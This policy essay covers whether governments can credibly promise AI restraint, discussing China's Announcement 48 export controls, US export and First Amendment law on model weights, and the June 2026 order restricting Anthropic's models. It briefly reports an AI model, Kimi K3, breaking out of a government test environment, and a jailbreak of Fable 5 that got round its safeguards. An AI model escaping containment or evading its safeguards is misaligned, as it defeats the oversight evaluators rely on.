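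The employees' companies face what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might accept a slowdown if its rivals did too, but none wants to slow down alone. A government could solve that problem by binding them all at once, but it doesn't follow that nobody else needs to be bound. In its statement of support, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI lists the open-source community among the partners it hopes will help develop the tools.

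*Coordinated Pausing*, an older scheme, shows what such a promise might contain. It sets out four ways to make leading developers stop when tests find dangerous capabilities. They could stop voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to stop, hire one auditor whose findings bind them all, or be required to stop by law. The law is the easiest of these for a government to promise. An agreement among the companies might also need government approval, because competitors who privately agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust rules.

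American legislators have started to put the heaviest duties on the biggest companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would apply its full licensing scheme only to developers with very large revenues and AI spending, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53, their 2025 law on leading developers, that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

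Amodei has proposed more than one threshold for mandatory testing. In June 2026 he proposed outside testing for powerful models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and would have let governments block those that failed, according to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). In July he called for tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but would have exempted less capable ones from start-ups and universities, Quartz (2026) reported. He also denied ever having asked for a ban on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 had just come close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, so a rule based on capability could well cover a Chinese company that gives its models away.

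### What happens to the followers

If the leaders slow down, the followers may overtake them. Suppose the leaders work at half speed for two years, which gives the world one of the extra years Amodei wants, and the followers start seven months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites figures in which Chinese models trail by about that much on average. If the followers keep going at full speed, they will end up five months ahead. The leaders stay in front only if the followers drop below about four-fifths of their old speed.

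ChinaTalk thinks the followers would slow down if the leaders did, because they train on the leaders' outputs, adopt methods that the leaders have already proved, and buy training data for much less a few months later. Without this help, ChinaTalk estimates, Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China. Both are forecasts about something that has never happened, and even ChinaTalk expects the leaders to lose a good part of their lead if their computing power or research methods are limited.

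Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips and to stop unauthorised distillation. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian, who quotes this line in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer, and suspects that in practice it is "the larger, the better". Beijing is unlikely to see that as mutual restraint. MIRI would use chip controls to hold the US and China to the same limit, whereas Amodei would use them to keep China behind.

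### Where the plans conflict

Under the MIRI draft, a university department with 32 H100s would have to move them to a monitored site even if it never trained a language model. Amodei's plan would place no obligations on the department. If a professor there found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the MIRI draft would probably prohibit that research. Under a promise that bound only the leading developers, the professor could publish the method, and every developer behind them could use it.

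The treatment of open releases differs just as much. Mowshowitz argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets everyone post any open model on Hugging Face, whatever the model can do. This is a serious problem for a promise that binds only the leaders once trailing developers can build something dangerous. Restraint by the leaders also does nothing about capabilities they already have. If the gap stays at seven months or a little more, then in the first half of 2027 somebody could match the agents behind the July hack and publish the weights, even if OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped training in the meantime.

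Controlling chips alone will work only if dangerous models keep needing more chips than a developer can hide, governments can find the chips already sold, and the model weights already online are safe enough to leave there. On Scher and colleagues' figures, the first condition could fail within a few years unless governments also restrict research, which few universities would accept.

People who would bind only the leading developers can leave universities alone, but they have to assume that the followers will slow down or remain behind, that society can survive whatever the followers can already build, and that somebody will use the extra time well. They also need a way to add a company to the list when it catches up. California can do that by passing another law, but under a treaty the United States and China would have to agree to the addition, and the company would probably be Chinese.

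## Beijing's hold over DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese start-ups

The view that only Beijing can promise restraint depends on Chinese companies doing what the central government tells them. Announcement 48, dated 16 October 2026, gave outsiders some new evidence on this. In it, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to control exports of the country's most advanced AI. A month later Alibaba launched its new flagship model without publishing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had by then weakened the hacking abilities of their latest models. These moves look like obedience, although the draft would not have forced Alibaba to withhold anything and would not stop any company from training a model.

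### What Announcement 48 would prohibit and restrict

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China dominates world production, according to ChinaTalk (2026). Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six of the AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted, meaning exporters would need a licence (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

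The prohibited entries fall into four groups, as set out in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

- AI that writes and mutates malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in its data security law, and offered as a service
- high-performance agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) for use in those same sensitive systems
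- very accurate detectors of synthetic media that protect China's cross-border data

The restricted list is longer and more varied. It includes AI that searches for software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, voiceprint recognition, translation of Chinese and minority languages, and methods of linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster. It also includes models trained on "important data", a broader category than core data. A developer would be exempt from this last restriction if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training set and the developer had taken security measures, kept the data out of the model's answers and not used it to make real progress in a sensitive field.

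The entry most relevant to a treaty covers the core technology of large models, meaning their weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training and running them faster. A model falls under the entry if it meets any of three tests.

| Test | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training computation | None as of 20 October 2026; the largest runs took about 2 × 10^25 |
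| At least two trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and, since November, Qwen4-Max |
| Global top ten in a public evaluation at the time of export | Kimi K3 (third on Artificial Analysis's ranking after its release), Qwen4-Max (sixth on the coding leaderboard Code Arena, according to Alibaba) and probably several more |

The computation test sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 53. It doesn't cover any developer in China yet, because Chinese developers are short of chips. Many of them build sparse models like DeepSeek's V3, which need less computation for their size. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion for each token, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). By the usual rule of thumb, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 235 trillion tokens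 to reach the threshold, about 16 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

So the size test has more effect for now. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed the threshold. It also points out that developers choose the parameter count, so one could stay under the threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion. Alibaba, at least, seems to be planning much larger models. In September it announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters, as reported in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

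The top-ten test is the broadest and the hardest to predict. A model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it handles, and the draft specifies no official ranking. A cheap, mediocre model that topped OpenRouter's usage table might count as world-leading. But a new model usually has no public score until people can use it, so it is unclear how the test would apply to a developer that published a model's weights on launch day. A developer that first sold access for a few weeks would have a ranking by the time it released the weights.

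### What counts as an export

The commerce ministry answered questions about the plan on the day it was announced, and ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints its statement in full. The ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreign customer who sends requests to a model over the internet receives answers but no technology, so paid access, apps and websites would remain unrestricted. "Lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own phone or computer would also remain unrestricted, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight".

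A company that hands restricted weights to a foreign customer would need a licence, even if it keeps the intellectual property. Running the model on its own cloud abroad would also count as exporting it, but the company could get a licence automatically. The ministry proposes the same treatment for open-source release, and describes the process as, in effect, "report and export". Technology that is already public, through open release or an academic paper, would fall outside the AI controls.

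The controls no longer apply to a model's weights once they are online. But National Law Review (2026) explains that a first release is not "already public", so the developer of a restricted model would still have to apply before uploading it. Nobody yet knows who will qualify for the automatic licence or how long it will take.

Moonshot would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse, to give the weights of a restricted model to one bank in Jakarta, but it would probably get an automatic licence to release them to everyone in the world, including that bank. A government that mainly wanted to keep dangerous capabilities away from strangers would make the public release harder to license than the transfer to the bank.

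The arrangement makes more sense if Beijing's main worry is that foreigners will acquire a company and its private know-how. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, interprets the announcement as an attempt to protect national assets and gain bargaining power against American chip controls. The ministry also promises extra help with technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body China has promoted. This policy determines who gets Chinese technology, but it need not slow the spread of AI overall.

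The ban on malicious-code technology is closer to restraint. The ministry justified it on the grounds that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might acquire such tools, according to the English version in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Prohibited technology gets no automatic licence, so a developer could not publish it as open source either. Under the draft rule, officials could stop the release of a general-purpose model if they decided it had crossed the threshold.

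### Registration now, rules later

Only the registration requirement in Announcement 48 is in force. Since 16 October, companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even in deals already under way. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. The company must tell the ministry the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and approximate price, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

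Companies file this registration without needing approval, and each decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be how the ministry intends to include open releases, since users can download models such as Kimi without signing one.

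Comments closed on 15 November. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson still described the rule as a draft two days later, and the ministries do not seem to have published a final version by early December. The previous revision took six and a half months, from a draft on 2 January 2025 to the final text on 15 July. The one before that took about a year, from late 2022 to December 2023. At the pace of these two revisions, the AI controls would become final between spring and late 2027.

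The draft rule may also get weaker. In the 2023 revision, the ministries narrowed or clarified some entries on new technologies after hearing from industry, according to *因时而变* (2024), by the Chinese lawyers 段, 鲁 and colleagues. The ministries also cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rule is final, because it won't cover anything already public.

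### What Beijing could do before the announcement

Beijing showed its reach most clearly in the case of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had already moved from China to Singapore when Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025. China's commerce ministry looked into the sale, the National Development and Reform Commission (the country's economic planning agency) led a security review, and Meta had to unwind the purchase. Under Announcement 48, a similar sale would require an export licence even if the company had moved to Singapore.

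Moving abroad did not put Manus out of Beijing's reach, which is good evidence that only Beijing can make the promise. But Beijing had an easy target. An acquisition takes months and involves a large, visible buyer with other interests to protect, whereas an engineer can upload a set of weights in an afternoon.

The government has also tried to keep AI talent in the country. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are right, Beijing can make it hard for a team to leave, but a travel ban would not stop its members from publishing their work from Hangzhou.

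Many more companies deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since 2023, any company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its model. Developers had completed filings for more than 700 products by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). Since Beijing can put hundreds of products through this procedure, it should be able to find the half-dozen developers that matter most to a treaty.

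The filing system would need changes before it could support a promise of AI restraint. It covers services for the public in China, so laboratories that only do research and companies that serve only foreigners do not have to file. The assessments have also concentrated on what chatbots say, especially about politics, and a model can pass while being very good at breaking into a hospital's network.

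Reuters reported in July 2026 that the commerce ministry had held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models. World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*, which relays the report, lists ideas that included restrictions on both closed and open models, criminal penalties for leaking core technology and limits on who could invest in AI start-ups. The October draft is much less strict. It leaves online access alone and adds the automatic licences. The companies may have talked the ministry out of the harsher version, or the ministry may have floated it without intending to adopt it. Either way, the ministry consulted the companies for months before it acted, and it would probably have to do the same before promising Washington anything.

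### How the companies have behaved since October

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies named as having completed the new procedure. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that both had registered and completed the steps for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reported this as an approval, but registration does not involve approval. Neither the ministry nor the two companies seem to have confirmed the post, whose main message was that AI companies could carry on as usual.

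It is unclear why the two companies registered. Neither had a model with two trillion parameters, and no Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP. They may have expected to meet the top-ten test or one of the entries on agents, or they may have registered as a precaution. If it was a precaution, the draft's vagueness is useful to Beijing, because a company that cannot tell whether a rule covers it will often comply anyway.

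Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after comments closed. It sells access to the model but has not published the weights, and has promised open weights only for smaller models in the series. The price list includes Singapore and Virginia. If Alibaba runs the model in data centres there, it has moved the weights abroad. The draft would count that as an export, but the export could qualify for an automatic licence.

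Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. One way to reduce these abilities is to leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, said this method balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

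Before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. The warnings gave those organisations a chance to start fixing the vulnerabilities early, but Z.ai still released the model.

### Obedience, profit or caution

Alibaba's decision is the weakest evidence of obedience to Beijing, although it has attracted the most attention. The company started keeping its best models closed in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, more than a year before Announcement 48. In April 2026 it released three closed models within three days. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) links the change to Alibaba's target of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years. Customers who can download the best model have less reason to rent it, while smaller open models still attract developers who may later pay for the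 large one.

In the summer, after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, Alibaba announced that it would open the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, as the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal reported. It kept Qwen4-Max closed, although that model is the same size. Alibaba may have changed its mind because of Beijing's export plans, but the draft offered near-automatic licences for this kind of release. Alibaba would therefore have been responding to a private warning, which nobody has reported, or to its own guess about what officials wanted. Competition is a simpler explanation of both decisions. Alibaba had to match a rival's open release in the summer, and in November it thought it had a model worth charging for.

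The cuts to cyber abilities are harder to explain by profit, because a model that is worse at attacking systems is probably also worse at some tasks that security firms pay for. But Tencent and Moonshot had a legal reason for the cuts. A model that met the malicious-code threshold would fall into the prohibited category and could not be released abroad. A company that depends on publishing weights benefits more from being able to release a model than from keeping the model's full cyber abilities.

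They also had reason to fear their own products. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would reach the point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Anthropic had withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release for similar reasons.

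Z.ai took precautions in August, two months before the draft, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer acts on its own view of the risk. This is not certain, because Z.ai attended the commerce ministry's summer meetings, where officials were already worried about what Mythos could do. Most likely, fear of misuse and fear of regulators both gave the companies reason to be cautious.

That is reassuring about this autumn's models but is weak evidence about a treaty. An order that conflicted with a company's interests would test a commitment to restraint. Moonshot would be a good example, since it has no cloud business on Alibaba's scale and owes much of its fame to Kimi K3's open weights. If Beijing told Moonshot to keep its next flagship closed, and it complied even as rivals gained users, that would be strong evidence of control. Ant Group and Manus both gave way under that kind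 of pressure, but no open-weight developer is known to have faced it yet.

### Who in China would have to agree

Other parts of the state want Chinese models to spread. On 20 July 2026, the same month Reuters reported on the commerce ministry's meetings, an industry ministry official announced that Chinese open-source models had passed ten billion downloads worldwide. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) presents the figure as a sign of the country's growing capacity for innovation. A promise to stop publishing the strongest weights would put at risk the success that the industry ministry is publicising. The economic planning agency wants both restraint and wider use, and is rushing out new safety standards while talking about AI's opportunities.

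The companies would have their own objections to an order to close their models. ChinaTalk calls openness China's "secret sauce" because Chinese developers that were behind their American rivals won foreign users' trust by showing them the weights and architecture. A start-up in that position gives up revenue in return for reputation, and such an order could leave it with neither.

Provincial governments would also have a say. Under existing procedures, a company that wants to export restricted technology applies to the commerce department of its province or city. ByteDance applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau in 2020, when President Trump was trying to force a sale of TikTok. DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou, so officials in Zhejiang province would normally handle their applications, and those officials have good reason to want Hangzhou's best-known companies to succeed.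 The city of Beijing already advertises how quickly it helps developers through the cyberspace regulator's procedure. By February 2026 it had 216 completed filings, more than any other place in China, and had cut the average time to two months with one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

These divisions would not stop the top leadership from getting its way with a few famous companies if it cared enough. It could take the decisions away from the provinces, as it did when it sent its own inspectors to tackle air pollution. The divisions matter more for the hundreds of smaller developers, whose cases would never reach a minister.

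### Controls on transfer, not on training

The biggest obstacle to using these rules for a treaty is what they cover. The ministries could fairly easily use Announcement 48 to ban publication of the strongest weights. They have already defined a large model and treated open release as an export, so they would only need to replace the automatic licence with an ordinary one and refuse to grant it. They could also make a licence depend on safety tests, although so far they have asked mainly who will receive the technology and how it will be used.

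The thresholds would still be a poor fit, because they depend more on China's competitive position than on how dangerous a model is. The commerce ministry has said it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. A model that could help someone attack a power grid in 2027 will still be able to do so in 2029. By then it will have dropped out of every top ten, and its developer may be free to publish it.

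A training ceiling or a pause would need a different law. Under the draft, a developer needs permission to export a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it can use any amount of computation to train a model it keeps in China. Alibaba could build its ten-trillion-parameter model, store the weights in Hangzhou and sell access worldwide without an export licence.

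## What American law allows Washington to promise about open releases

Under Beijing's draft, a Chinese developer would have to apply for a licence before uploading the weights of a restricted model, even if approval were automatic. No American rule requires this of Meta, or of a professor with a model on a university server. Washington would need such a rule before it could promise China that nobody in the United States would publish a model above some threshold. A developer could then challenge the rule under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Trump administration has not tried to write such a rule, partly because it wants more American open models.

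### Publishing a model takes it out of the export rules

The Export Administration Regulations govern what people may send out of the United States, including software and technical knowledge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. The regulations also cover some transfers inside the country. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export.

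Under section 734.7, the regulations do not cover published technology or software. Either counts as published once the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, and posting it on an open website is enough. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an older set of official answers to exporters' questions, extends this to the act of publishing. A scientist who sends a paper to a publisher abroad needs no licence, because the rules do not cover technology that the transfer itself makes public. By the same reasoning, Meta would need no licence to upload a new model, since the upload publishes it.

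If Commerce put such a model's weights on its control list, Meta would need permission to send them to one foreign customer but could post them publicly without filing an application. Under Beijing's draft, Moonshot would have to file one before posting its weights.

In January 2025, President Biden's officials created a control category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but deliberately excluded open weights because they judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Trump's BIS announced that May that it was rescinding the whole rule. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives a practical reason why open models have escaped licensing: nobody can contain their spread after publication.

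Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is the period before the upload, when the developer holds the only copies. After that, the government could control only the other things users need, such as chips and rented computing power.

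Commerce could close the gap before the upload without asking Congress, because the exclusion for published technology is a regulation. It narrowed the exclusion in 2020, so that files for 3D-printing guns stay under export control even after someone posts them online. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the regulations, also exempts Commerce from the usual requirement to consult the public before changing them. Commerce could therefore write a similar exception for the weights of very capable models within weeks, if the administration wanted one.

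Just Security expects export controls on open models to be porous, and instead favors assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release. But this proposal also requires an official or someone else with the power to block a release before the model is uploaded. A developer who challenged that decision would probably start by citing a set of court cases about encryption.

### What the encryption cases decided

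In the early 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as an academic paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department refused permission for both, and he sued.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, traces the case through the courts. A district court ruled for Bernstein, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one that his source code was speech. The majority reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in code much as mathematicians do in equations. It declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer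 runs. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government let Bernstein post his work before those judges ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding, although other courts still cite it.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on the internet for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence to export the programs in electronic form. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules, which the government had already relaxed, were lawful.

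So neither case established a general right to export software. In 2001 the Second Circuit cited Bernstein's case and accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally. A government lawyer defending a limit on weights would make much the same argument.

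### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein thinks weights have a weaker claim to protection than Snuffle did. A programmer can read source code, but even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. People share weights mainly so that computers can run the model. Weights are the best source of information about themselves, but the legal scholar Orin Kerr has pointed out that this is true of everything. A padlock is not speech, even though handing it over is the best way to teach somebody how that particular padlock works.

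Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. People may have a constitutional right to use a model, as they have to play a video game, and a ban on distributing weights could interfere with that right. He answers that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. That answer works for someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails, but less well for a researcher who studies what happens inside a model or a hospital that cannot send patients' records to another company. He also accepts that publishing weights as a protest against AI regulation would be speech. The government could still win such a case if its rule served an important purpose unrelated to silencing the protest.

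Others disagree about how much protection language models deserve. One Lawfare article argues that they are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Preventing a massive cyberattack is surely a compelling interest, but the government would have to prove that the particular model made one more likely. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, argues that the free-speech case against SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill of 2024, was quite weak, including the part about distributing weights. Its writers reached this view despite disagreeing about whether the bill was good policy.

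Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but advises legislators to build free-speech protections into any licensing system. That is sensible advice for treaty drafters, because the Supreme Court may not settle the question for years. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They would still treat a limit on open releases as a prior restraint, meaning that an official decides in advance what people may publish. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

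The classic case on licensing speech is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system of requiring cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly and, to stop a film, must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The court must also rule promptly. An AI licence built on this model would give officials a fixed number of weeks to test a model, after which they would have to allow its release or persuade a judge to block it. Washington could run such a system, but a judge would have the final word on each model, so an American promise that no dangerous model would ever be published would depend on judges' decisions.

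The government would be most vulnerable early in a lawsuit. If a judge suspended the rule for even a day, the developer could upload the weights, and winning on appeal would not bring them back. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let a Texas company post its 3D-printing files for guns while its case continued, partly because the files would stay online forever if the company later lost. The same reasoning applies to weights, so a court is more likely to keep them offline during a case.

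Research papers are much harder to restrict. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher expect that classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint. Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, whose limits on research into better training methods may be the hardest part for an American government to enforce. A professor who finds a cheaper way to train models therefore has a much stronger legal position than one who uploads a finished model.

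### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models in a single evening, without a new statute or a court order. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Because it could not check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam explains, Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Lawfare describes this as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

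Reddie traces the order to a researcher at Amazon who found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, that might have helped people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. Anthropic thought the alarm was excessive. It said the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which rival models could also do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the letter didn't describe the danger in enough detail for anyone else to judge.

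The legal basis was doubtful. BIS used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It also doubts that using a hosted model counts as an export at all. A customer in Paris who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code, and BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

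Commerce might reply that a foreign company could copy the model's abilities by collecting enough answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, from which a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code. The rules still do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. Rozenshtein (2026) was less sceptical in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, compared the order to a licensing system for speech.

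Legion Legaltech, a company that objected to the order, sued on 23 June, but the administration retreated before the courts could decide much. On 26 June Commerce let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had produced "significant progress" on the risks. Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them proactively. Bove (2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

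The episode weakens the view that only Beijing can command its companies. Anthropic thought the order was wrong and obeyed it the same day, although the legal argument against it was strong. A company that wants government contracts, and may need licences for its next model too, has good reason not to fight an order about this one.

But Anthropic could comply because it runs Fable 5 on servers it controls. If Commerce had sent the same letter to Meta about a model that people had already downloaded, Meta could have removed the file from its own website and done little else. An order covering an unreleased open model would have to arrive before the upload, so officials would need to know what the model could do while it was still private. They would have a better legal case than they had against Anthropic in one respect, because Harvard Law Review accepts that giving a foreigner the weights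 themselves is probably a release of technology. But giving the weights to everybody counts as publication, at least until Commerce changes the exclusion.

The order also gave open-weight developers a selling point. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run without worrying about borders, according to Lawfare. Z.ai must have prepared the release before it knew about the order, but a foreign customer who had just lost Fable 5 could see the advantage of owning a copy.

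### Washington's policy on American open models

Nothing comparable has happened to an American open-weight developer, and current policy favors the opposite approach. Trump signed an executive order on AI in June 2026, and a framework for voluntary government testing followed in August. The framework exempts American open-weight models, as The Wall Street Journal first reported. OpenAI can volunteer its closed flagship for testing, but the exemption covers its open-weight models, which it cannot recall once released.

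Tech Policy Press published an argument for ending the exemption and banning open models that fail a safety review. Supporters of the exemption often say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. The article answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. The objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans is harder to answer, since a developer in Hangzhou could publish a similar model a few months later. A treaty with China would at least cover that developer, so the objection is stronger against a ban by Washington alone than against a mutual one.

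The exemption suits an administration that wants American companies to compete with Qwen and Kimi. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the country needed leading open models "founded on American values". Industry has also pushed for open models. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that start-ups and universities need models they can adapt without paying to train their own. When ComplexDiscovery counted, the letter had 77 signatories, including late joiners OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon. Anthropic still opposes a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

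It is less clear how much the government will do to help. In August 2026, the White House published a national security technology strategy that lists AI among 15 critical fields. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages. However, the strategy says its lists are incomplete, and the White House science office was still due to produce a separate plan for AI at the time.

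### Meta's changes of course

Meta was once the main American champion of open weights, and its record suggests that the government has had little to do with such decisions. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. Two senators complained in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. A month later Meta released Llama 2 for the public, including most businesses, to download. When it published a much larger version in July 2024, Zuckerberg explained that openness did little harm to Meta's business because, unlike OpenAI, Meta did not rely on selling access to models.

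By the summer of 2025, just as the White House was asking for more open models, he was saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. According to Global Times (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report from December 2025, Meta's engineers used Alibaba's Qwen among other models to train a system code-named Avocado. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and published the weights of Muse Glimmer that August.

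Nobody has reported that an official ordered any of these changes. Meta released Muse Glimmer in the same month as the testing exemption, but it must have started work on the model well before then. Competition explains the sequence better. Meta opened its models when it wanted developers to build on them, closed one when it had spent heavily to catch up with OpenAI, and opened another after Chinese companies had taken over the market for open models. An American negotiator who told Beijing in May that Meta had given up open releases would have been wrong within three months.

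### Restricting Chinese models at home

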